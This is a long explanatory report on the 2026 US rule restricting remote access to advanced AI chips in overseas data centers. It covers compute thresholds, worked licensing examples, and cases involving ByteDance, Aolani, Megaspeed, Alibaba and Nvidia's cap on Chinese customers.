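The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) discouraged some of these rentals before it restricted them. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that a foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List. That month BIS also advised exporters to scrutinize data centers above 10 megawatts more closely, according to National Law Review. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it made checks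 against unauthorized remote access a license condition. But a Malaysian provider that rented chips to a Chinese bank for ordinary work still seemed to need no license.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress considered closing the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would have redefined "exports" to include remote access to computing power (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Carnegie Endowment, a think tank). The act would not have banned any rentals by itself. BIS would first have had to write rules under its new authority, and cloud providers would then have had to check that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed. BIS could have imposed civil and criminal penalties on providers in the United States and abroad.

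The House passed a first version of the bill in 2024 as part of a package of bills on China, but it stalled in the Senate. According to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House passed a revised version by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. BIS had argued for the bill, but it had still not become law when BIS acted without it in November.

When BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, had written and directed it. This is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule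 that BIS did not write. The statement doesn't change the rule's legal effect, but it suggests that companies hoping for a softer version will have to persuade other parts of the government as well as BIS.

### How section 744.24 works

The rule's main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, restricts the hardware, and nothing in the rule redefines renting as an export. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are destined for a data center that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Covered companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

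The provision applies to advanced chips, the computers and other products that contain them, and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. WilmerHale notes that the provision has no exception for data centers run by American companies. An American cloud company can therefore ship chips to its own site in Malaysia without the new destination license for that country, but may still need a license under section 744.24 because of the customers it serves there.

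**Customers.** Morrison Foerster notes that Hong Kong companies count as Chinese. The rule also covers computing power that a data center provides "for" a covered company through a third party. According to Holland & Knight, BIS means this to cover customers that train models for a covered company, help with the training or provide models to it. For example, if a Singaporean lab with no Chinese owners rents ten racks to train a model under contract for a phone maker in Shenzhen, the computing power counts even if the phone maker never logs in. Read literally, the part about providing models could even reach a French developer that licenses a finished model to a Chinese carmaker.

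TPP is a rate, like horsepower, so on its face the licensing limit takes no account of time. An operator would exceed it by renting a Chinese company ten of Nvidia's GB200 racks for a weekend, but not by renting out four racks for five years. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit. However, that figure counted chips shipped to a buyer, whereas the new one counts the computing power a data center makes available to covered companies. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting what such companies receive at a site, which suggests that two unrelated Chinese customers with three racks each would together put an operator over the limit.

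**Linked data centers.** Operators can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading chips over several buildings. BIS counts separate sites together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", and a digital link between them is enough. Cloud companies often build their networks this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity they rent to covered companies from the rest.

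**Later changes of use.** A data center may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive and sign one a year later. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a chip that sits legally in a foreign data center and never moves. BIS treats the switch to a restricted use as an in-country transfer, so the operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients about this in advance.

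**Checks on owners.** BIS expects a company selling servers to a data center to obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. These checks go further than the license requirement, which depends on where a customer is headquartered. For instance, a Singaporean startup whose only investor lives in Shanghai may not be a covered company, but the data center's operator is still supposed to find out about the investor. Jones Day treats companies under such ownership or control as covered too. Until BIS explains how the two standards relate, a cautious operator will probably do the same.

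**Presumed knowledge.** A German operator might refuse to name its customers because its contracts promise confidentiality. BIS treats the refusal as a red flag and presumes that the seller has "knowledge" of a restricted use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. The same applies if the operator is willing to answer but doesn't know. This puts pressure on operators that US regulators would struggle to reach directly, since those that won't answer may be unable to buy chips. BIS can also notify a company individually that it needs a license for particular items.

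**Licenses and the recommender exclusion.** No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule excludes computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the system is designed and used only for that purpose and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent a large cluster in Thailand to decide which shoes to show each visitor. The exclusion does not cover tools that generate new content. If the retailer also uses the cluster to generate product descriptions, the operator can no longer rely on the exclusion for that cluster.

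**Existing services.** Data centers that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies before the rule was published have 90 days from November 19, 2026, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Applying by then isn't enough. BIS says operators without a license by the deadline "face future export restrictions".

It is less clear what law an operator would break by missing the deadline. Its chips are already in place and their use hasn't changed, so there may be no export, reexport or transfer to license. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition these licenses would lift. Nor does BIS define "significant" for this purpose, though it seems to mean the 12 million threshold. The practical threat may be to the operator's future chip purchases, since a data center that can't buy new chips for three years loses much of its business whether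 or not BIS can fine it over the chips it already has.

### A worked example in Japan

A hypothetical Japanese operator has a large data center in Osaka and a second site in Fukuoka. A Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese group wants to rent GB200 racks from the operator, which would buy and own them. Sending the chips to Japan doesn't in itself require a license. The subsidiary is a covered company because its parent is in China.

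National Law Review puts each of the 72 chips in a GB200 rack at about 36,000 TPP:

TPP per rack = 72 × 36,000 = 2,592,000

Four racks come to 10,368,000, below the limit of 12 million, and five come to 12,960,000, above it. These totals are estimates from performance figures, but they don't need to be exact, because four racks stay within the limit and five exceed it for any rack rated above 2.4 million and no higher than 3 million.

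| What the customer rents | Aggregate TPP | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 racks in Osaka | 10,368,000 | No |
| 5 racks in Osaka | 12,960,000 | Yes |
| 3 racks in Osaka and 2 in Fukuoka, with the sites linked | 12,960,000 | Yes |
| 3 racks in Osaka and 2 in Fukuoka, with the sites not linked | 7,776,000 and 5,184,000 | No |
| 4 racks in Osaka, plus 200 H100s there that it already rents | 13,534,400 | Yes |

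The split between Osaka and Fukuoka helps the operator only if the two sites work separately. If its software moves the customer's jobs from one to the other when one is busy, BIS will probably treat them as linked. An ordinary internet connection presumably doesn't count as a link, because otherwise nearly every data center in the world would be linked to every other. Cases in between are much less clear, such as a customer that stores its data at both sites but runs its training jobs at only one.

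In the last row, the H100s that the customer already rents use up 3,166,400 TPP of the limit, so the customer could add only three of the four new racks. This case is the easiest to miss because the operator's sales team might think of the new racks as a separate order.

Who applies for the license depends on how the racks reach the customer. If the operator orders a fifth rack and the server maker knows it is for the Chinese-owned customer, the server maker needs a license to ship it. If the operator instead reassigns to that customer a spare rack it bought for a Japanese bank, that reassignment is the transfer, so the operator has to apply.

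### The older rule and the phrase "for an entity"

Staying at four racks may not be enough to avoid needing a license, because BIS now says the 2023 headquarters test in section 744.23 has always covered remote use. Under its interpretation, chips are "for an entity" if that entity buys them, even indirectly, or remotely uses more than 50 percent of the data center's computing power.

The 50 percent test is based on a share and section 744.24 on an amount, so they apply to different data centers. In the table, one Chinese company rents GB200 racks in data centers that contain only those racks.

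| Racks in the data center | Racks the Chinese company rents | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | No | Yes, 67% |
| 10 | 4 | No | No, 40% |
| 10 | 6 | Yes | Yes, 60% |
| 100 | 5 | Yes | No, 5% |

The share test has no minimum size, so on BIS's reading it covers a small operator that devotes a single rack to one Chinese tenant and has no other customers. At a large cloud company, one customer would rarely use close to 50 percent. It is unclear whether the test is met when two unrelated Chinese companies use 30 percent each, because BIS wrote about "an entity" in the singular. Nvidia seems to have taken the cautious view. In early November 2026 it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

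BIS's wording about indirect purchases raises another problem for the Japanese operator. If the Chinese group's advance payments fund the racks, and the operator wouldn't have ordered them otherwise, BIS could argue that the group is the real buyer, in which case the threshold of 12 million wouldn't matter.

Lawyers call this reading retroactive because BIS applies it to shipments since 2023. A server maker that supplied a Malaysian data center in 2024, knowing that one Chinese tenant would use most of its capacity, may have relied on BIS's published advice that renting wasn't an export. BIS now says the shipment needed a license and that companies should voluntarily disclose such violations.

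The textual argument for BIS is that "for" is broader than "to". If a Chinese company asks a firm in Singapore to buy chips on its behalf, the chips are plainly "for" the Chinese company, and a rule that missed this would be easy to evade. It is harder to extend the word to a tenant who uses 51 percent of a building's computing power. The regulation contained neither that percentage nor any mention of remote users, and BIS had not withdrawn its old advice.

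BIS's conduct also counts against its reading. Its guidance of May 31, 2026 described the requirement as applying to exports "to entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau, or to those with a parent there. In May 2025, BIS issued a warning about training models for Chinese companies, which would have been a strange way to describe transactions that often needed a license already. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access through third countries, and Wiley says more firmly that they didn't bar it. BIS's reading seems reasonable for hidden purchases but weak for ordinary rentals.

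Companies still have to decide whether to disclose old shipments. Exyte, a German company, disclosed that its Chinese affiliate had arranged deliveries of ordinary American goods to a listed chipmaker, and it cooperated with BIS. It still paid a $1.5 million penalty in January 2026, as Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* reports, although the statutory maximum was about $5.7 million. A company that thinks BIS is wrong about the law may be reluctant to disclose its shipments if it could still have to pay a reduced penalty.

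### The argument for controlling rented computing power

Supporters of cloud controls start from a simple complaint: it makes little sense to stop a company from buying a chip and then let it use the same chip over the internet. To get from there to a rule like section 744.24, one has to accept roughly the following:

1. Rented chips can do most of what the chip controls are supposed to prevent.
2. Chinese companies rent enough of them abroad to matter.
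3. The government has the legal power to restrict the rentals.
4. Restricting them would slow Chinese developers down, because they couldn't easily get the computing power elsewhere.
5. The benefits are worth the costs in lost business, intelligence and diplomacy.

Tan argues that remote access is more than enough for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis. Physical possession matters more for autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions, where a distant data center is of little use. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but renting does leave the chip's owner with more control than selling, because the owner can cut off a customer's access but can't easily recover a server sold to a buyer in Shenzhen. Opponents use this difference to argue for waiting.

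**How much Chinese companies rent.** Tan cites reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had remote access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. At 36,000 TPP each, Tencent's chips total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the new threshold. Skeptics reply that individual renters are often too small to matter. In Tan's account, INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The objection is reasonable for INF Tech but not for Tencent. It also supports raising the threshold, since INF Tech's chips, if they were B200s, would total about seven times the current limit.

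**Legal authority.** BIS clearly regulates chip exports, and even before the rule, Tan thought it could restrict foreign clouds by attaching conditions to chip licenses. Most of section 744.24 stays close to this power because it covers chips that are about to be shipped, based on what the buyer will do with them. The authority looks weaker where nothing is shipped, as with services that were already running in November. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule, and takes BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the agency thought it needed new powers.

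That support is suggestive but not conclusive. An agency may ask for clear authority when it already has an arguable claim to it, and the bill would also have covered data centers inside the United States, which BIS had good reason to think it could not regulate. BIS's authority seems fairly strong over new shipments, weaker over later changes of use, and weakest over existing services.

The rule may have its largest effect soon and then weaken, partly because it helps create alternatives to Nvidia's chips. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that Chinese chipmakers haven't kept up with demand, though he thought supply could start to improve in 2027. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, expected higher costs and slower innovation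 for Chinese AI companies, but "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, who would have the home market to themselves.

Evasion would weaken it further. Tan mentions anonymous shell companies, networks that disguise a user's location, and training runs spread over several clusters. Under the threshold, a Chinese company could legally spread its computing over several clusters by renting four racks from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of more than 100 million TPP, if the sites didn't count as linked. Ten small clusters are much less useful than one large one for training a single big model, but they would be adequate for serving customers or running many experiments.

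The most obvious alternative is to rent in the United States. According to National Law Review, section 744.24 doesn't apply to chips in American data centers because they haven't been exported. This rule therefore wouldn't stop a Chinese company that loses its racks in Osaka from renting replacements in Virginia. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this. The Remote Access Security Act would have closed off rentals both abroad and in the United States at the same time.

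Some people think Chinese developers should still be allowed to rent computing power in the United States, because they may reveal something about what they can do. US law lets the government collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have mostly rented in third countries to avoid this surveillance. If so, fewer of them will start renting in the United States than price alone would suggest, and those that do will be easier to watch.

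The visibility argument is therefore a weaker objection to the November rule than it first looks. It applies to American clouds with sites abroad, but US agencies can see much less of what happens in a locally owned data center in Malaysia. BIS may even learn more about who rents there from the new customer checks. Nobody outside government can say how valuable the intelligence is, and cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run.

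Tan cites forecasts that the Southeast Asian data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. Operators now have to vet customers more thoroughly and may lose some of them. Some operators could switch to Chinese chips to avoid this, although China currently has few to export. Nvidia argues that wide access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of controls answer that rented American chips help Chinese developers compete with American ones, so controls may benefit the AI industry even if they reduce chip sales. The balance between these effects depends mostly on how quickly Chinese chips improve.

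Some opponents accept that the United States should eventually restrict cloud access but want to keep the threat in reserve, because Washington can cut off rented chips quickly in a crisis but can do so only once. Supporters think the restriction creates leverage, because a Chinese company that can't rent a Blackwell chip has more reason to want a license for an H200. China could also retaliate, as it did with rare earths after the Affiliates Rule. The new rule came out the same week Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, where export controls were expected to be on the agenda.

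Third countries also object because the rule makes their companies answer to a foreign regulator about customers they serve at home. Commerce has not tried to soften this demand. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Stan reports that possible penalties include import restrictions and further license requirements.

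## How Chinese AI companies obtained computing power outside China

After the United States cut off exports of advanced AI chips to China in late 2022, renting the same chips in other Asian countries became very common, according to a Bloomberg report published by Hindustan Times as *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Some Chinese groups had an overseas subsidiary buy chips outright, which differs from renting mainly in who owns the hardware.

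| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who runs the site | Who pays | Who uses the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase by an overseas subsidiary | The subsidiary | The subsidiary, or a landlord that rents it space | The Chinese group, which buys the hardware | The Chinese group |
| Long lease | A foreign-owned cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company buys the hardware, and the Chinese group pays rent, sometimes years ahead | The Chinese group |
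| Short rental | A local provider | The provider | The Chinese developer, for one project | The developer's engineers |

In all three cases the chips stay outside China, and only data and finished models cross its border. Diversion, by contrast, means moving controlled chips to a place or user that US law forbids, usually by smuggling servers into China. It has been illegal since the controls began. Most companies treated leasing as lawful until November 2026, and law firms have questioned BIS's claim that some leases needed a license before then.

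### Buying through a subsidiary

Buying servers gives a Chinese group the most control, because no cloud provider can cut off its access and it can resell the servers or move them to another building. US law has also treated buying more strictly than other arrangements. BIS says sellers have needed a license for such sales since November 2023, although many apparently thought it had stopped enforcing the requirement between May 2025 and May 2026.

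Asia Times reports that many Chinese companies used that year to build data center racks in Singapore and Malaysia and buy large quantities of Nvidia chips. BIS let operators keep using chips they already had, so most of this hardware is probably still running. One Chinese commentator it quotes expected companies to manage on existing stock for a while and then struggle to upgrade. The May 2026 guidance also had no transition period for orders signed but not yet shipped.

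The same commentator's suggestion that the affected data centers might switch to Nvidia's older H200 looks mistaken, because BIS still presumes it will deny H200 licenses for Chinese groups' sites outside China. Another commentator argued more convincingly that it is hard to prove who ultimately owns a buyer when its corporate structure spans several countries, and that foreign governments have no duty to help Washington trace the ownership.

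### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported the largest lease for which many details are public. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would own and run the cluster. Aivres, a server maker, would supply it as 500 GB200 racks with 72 chips each, at a cost of around $2.5 billion.

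Tom's Hardware could not establish who was funding the project, although someone had already made initial payments. Aolani said it was operating with roughly $100 million worth of equipment at the time, so the new cluster would be worth about 25 times as much as its existing hardware. Investors including K3 Ventures, a Singaporean venture capital firm, had set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani said its customers do not own its chips or have any claim over them.

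That statement matters legally, because BIS could treat ByteDance as an indirect buyer if its payments had financed the racks.

ByteDance wanted the cluster for AI research outside China and for its customers in other countries. The Decoder notes that the company earned about a quarter of its revenue abroad and had sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. ByteDance had been leasing H100 servers from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025 and was considering another cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

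Nvidia had no objection, and said the export rules were designed to allow clouds outside controlled countries. It also said its compliance staff clear every cloud partner before the partner receives chips. ByteDance was not on the Entity List, and shipments to Malaysia typically needed no license at the time.

Under the remote access rule, the same plan would far exceed the limit above which a seller needs a license. At about 36,000 TPP per chip:

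36,000 chips × 36,000 TPP = 1,296,000,000 TPP

1,296,000,000 ÷ 12,000,000 = 108

The cluster is about 108 times the threshold. ByteDance could use only four of the 500 racks without putting Aolani's supplier over the threshold. Aolani has until February 17, 2027 to get a license for any large service it was already providing before the rule came out.

Aolani may not have installed the whole cluster. In September 2026, Aolani (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia under which it expects to deploy 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. It said this would bring its total to over 48,000 chips, which implies that it has roughly 26,000 others, about 10,000 fewer than the reported ByteDance cluster alone. Either part of the cluster had not yet been installed, or Aolani had changed the plan, perhaps by replacing some of the B200s with the newer chips.

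The supplier, Aivres, is based in California but has ownership links to Inspur, the Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*. The Affiliates Rule would not change Aivres's position if the company is incorporated in the United States, because the rule covers only foreign companies.

### Other leases and a short rental

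ByteDance also rented chips in Europe. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, Spring, used these chips at a Norwegian data center of the British cloud company Nscale. Nscale did not name ByteDance in its filings for a US stock market listing, and a supporting document described Spring, which accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, only as a significant customer.

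Two thousand B200s total about 72 million TPP, six times the new threshold. BIS's other test might also apply, given the 73 percent revenue figure. That test covers cases where one Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. Revenue is an imperfect measure of that share because Nscale may have several sites and customers may pay different prices.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models partly in Singapore and Malaysia, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. According to TechSpot's summary, the shift began that April, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The two companies typically signed long leases with non-Chinese operators, which kept legal control of the hardware. Parts of the training runs for Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao models took place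 on these leased clusters, which used chips from families such as the H100 and A100.

Many Chinese companies then run the finished models on domestic chips. Training requires thousands of chips working closely together, and developers still prefer to do it with Nvidia's hardware and software. Serving users is easier to spread across weaker chips. Offshore computing power may therefore matter more to Chinese developers than one would expect from its share of their total chips.

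DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company known for cheap and capable models, was an exception. The Financial Times's sources said it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans to keep training in China, and that Huawei had stationed engineers at its headquarters to help it adapt to Chinese chips. According to The Decoder, The Information later reported that DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken out of Southeast Asian data centers and shipped to China. If that is right, these chips were diverted, whereas the chips Alibaba and ByteDance leased stayed where they were.

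In the best-known short rental, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Asia Times. The Journal found no apparent violation of any law. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that Chinese companies can't import the chips, but can send their data abroad, train a model there and bring it back.

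If each server had eight H100s, a common configuration, the engineers had access to 2,400 chips, or about 38 million TPP, roughly three times the 2026 threshold. Renting this many chips for even a few weeks would now require a license if the engineers' employer had its headquarters in China.

### Alibaba and Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that leased Nvidia chips to Alibaba. US authorities are investigating it for possible export control violations. The company began as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese gaming company. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, helped spin it off in early 2023, owned it for a few months and sold it that November to Swiftdata, a newly formed company in Singapore.

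Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) found that the same two Singapore citizens were listed as the only officers of both companies. From 2023 to 2024, Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion, and its revenue grew from zero to $294 million. On paper, Megaspeed was incorporated in Singapore and had a Singaporean parent. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Such ties alone would not make Megaspeed Chinese under the headquarters test.

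Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, according to The Information. Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. That June, Apex prepaid up to nearly $474 million, and Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral. Speedmatrix also pledged equipment to Apex. That pledge was still active in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*.

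A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the prepayment worked as a deposit. Small cloud companies commonly wait to buy chips until they have a guaranteed customer. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases with billions of dollars sent through Apex.

Internal records that Reuters described on December 1, 2026 are some evidence that Apex's money paid for hardware. The entries include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit may have covered roughly the full price of the machines. If so, Megaspeed would have held title to chips that its customer had largely paid for, and BIS could call Apex an indirect purchaser. However, both entries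 were changes to an agreement for computing services, and prepaying for a service isn't the same as buying the equipment.

Bloomberg analyzed Malaysian and Indonesian trade records and found that Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed began importing in June 2024, within a week of Apex's prepayment. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed rented much of this computing power to Alibaba.

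US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls, and they suspect that some of its chips went to China. They have not publicly accused it of renting chips to Alibaba. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

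On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but didn't say that any had occurred. An Entity List decision requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* cites a report of restricted Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed. If investigators confirm it, that would be much more serious than anything in the leases.

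| Party | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Leads a criminal investigation; Bot Mutiny found no reports of charges as of November 24 |
| BIS | Requires a license for any item under the EAR going to the seven companies, and presumes denial |
| Singapore | Police are investigating suspected breaches of Singaporean law |
| Malaysia | The trade ministry is checking whether Speedmatrix reexported chips |
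| Megaspeed | Denies wrongdoing; has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance |
| Alibaba | Calls the listing "erroneous", says Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to contest it |

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia has required permits for moving advanced American AI chips out of the country since July 2025, so an undeclared shipment since then could break both Malaysian and American law. Megaspeed has not published how many chips it owns. A full count of the chips still in Malaysia would help show whether any had been moved to China.

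MSFusion, a Malaysian company among the seven, denied any equity link with Megaspeed, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. But The Straits Times found that Megaspeed's 2024 financial statements, the latest available, list MSFusion as a subsidiary.

Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

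By early November 2026, Nvidia had reportedly started restricting these leases itself. The Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) adds that the condition applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff communicated it verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. It said US policy encouraged cloud companies everywhere to build on American technology and to "win business everywhere they can", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

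Nvidia's condition is stricter than BIS's 50 percent test in one way, because it counts all of an operator's Chinese customers together, while BIS's test refers to a single entity. But an operator can meet the condition and still need a license. In a data center with 100 GB200 racks, Chinese customers could rent 49 and stay within Nvidia's limit. Those 49 racks would total about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold in the remote access rule that followed about two weeks later.

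The condition could still hurt operators that depend on one Chinese tenant. Nscale would have failed it on its 2025 revenue if Nvidia had applied it then. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes foreign cloud providers scrambling to respond, and quotes the view that it "will definitely hurt business". But verbal instructions are hard for outsiders to check, and an operator could meet a revenue test by adding customers elsewhere without reducing the computing power it gives its Chinese tenants.

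### Buying chips legally in China

The H200 has been a possible alternative for Chinese companies since January 2026. Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2026), BIS reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, but the B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high.

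BIS caps the computing power shipped to China and Macau at 50 percent of what US customers have received in the same product since it went on sale. If US customers had received 600,000 H200s for use in the United States, up to 300,000 could go to China. A chip that Nvidia designed only for the Chinese market would have no US sales, so its cap would be zero. The rule therefore discourages a return to China-only models like the H20, even ones within the performance limits.

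A license applicant must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out military users. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must also list any intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Cloud companies need BIS's agreement to transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application. These requirements give BIS some information about Chinese computing use that it wouldn't get from an ordinary hardware sale.

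Only exports from the United States get case-by-case review, so a shipment of H200s straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. To get that review, the exporter has to bring the chips to the United States, where an independent lab tests a sample, and then ship them to China.

The Decoder reports that in January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The buyers still needed BIS to grant the licenses. At 15,832 TPP each, 400,000 chips would come to about 6.3 billion TPP, nearly five times the planned Aolani cluster. The cap would allow that many only if US customers had received at least 800,000 H200s.

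The Chinese government has been ambivalent about these purchases. To support domestic suppliers such as Huawei, it asked major technology companies to consider Chinese chips first, and in late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from data centers with state funding. Asia Times has reported that Nvidia halted H200 production as China backed Huawei's chips.

This gives Chinese companies another reason to go abroad. A developer that rents Nvidia chips in Johor gets newer hardware than the H200 without openly ignoring a request to buy Chinese chips, but the company it rents from or a foreign government can cut off its access. Some of the demand for offshore computing power therefore comes from Chinese policy as well as American controls. Asia Times mentions both in explaining why Chinese firms look to Singapore and Malaysia.

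### How much computing power was involved

The public figures measure different things, so adding them together would be misleading.

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimates cited by Reuters | "Hundreds of thousands" of chips | Chips that may have reached Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad | Unnamed sources and no published method |
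| Wall Street Journal | 36,000 chips, $2.5 billion | ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani | A plan, not a delivery |
| Bloomberg | $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed bought | Doesn't identify who used it |
| Reuters, from one source | $4.2 billion | Apex's prepayments to Megaspeed and other companies | Payments for services, not chips |
| Reuters, from internal records | $13.3 billion | Megaspeed's contracts, deposits, loans and related deals | Overlapping entries, and no end users |
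| C4ADS | $15.1 million | Restricted chips it traced to buyers or destinations in China and Hong Kong | Covers only cases visible in public documents |

The "hundreds of thousands" estimate is the most striking and the hardest to check. ByteDance's planned cluster would cost about $69,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack. At that price, even 200,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $14 billion, three times what Megaspeed spent. Bloomberg ranks Megaspeed as Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia processors, so for the estimate to be right, there would have to be several other buyers not much smaller. That is possible, especially if many of the chips were older and cheaper. Nvidia booked about a fifth of its $215.9 billion revenue for the year to January 2026 in Singapore, though chips from sales booked there may end up in another country. But the estimate shouldn't carry much weight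 until someone publishes the method behind it.

Trade data are better evidence because importers have to declare shipments to customs. They show that a lot of hardware reached Malaysia and Indonesia, but not who logged in to it or whether it later left. The $13.3 billion total is easier to misread because it includes about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to the Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A customer's deposit and the purchase it pays for could also appear as separate entries. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) also says readers shouldn't add the prepayments to Bloomberg's $4.6 billion. Reuters found no evidence in the records that Chinese companies used the chips remotely or that anyone shipped them to China.

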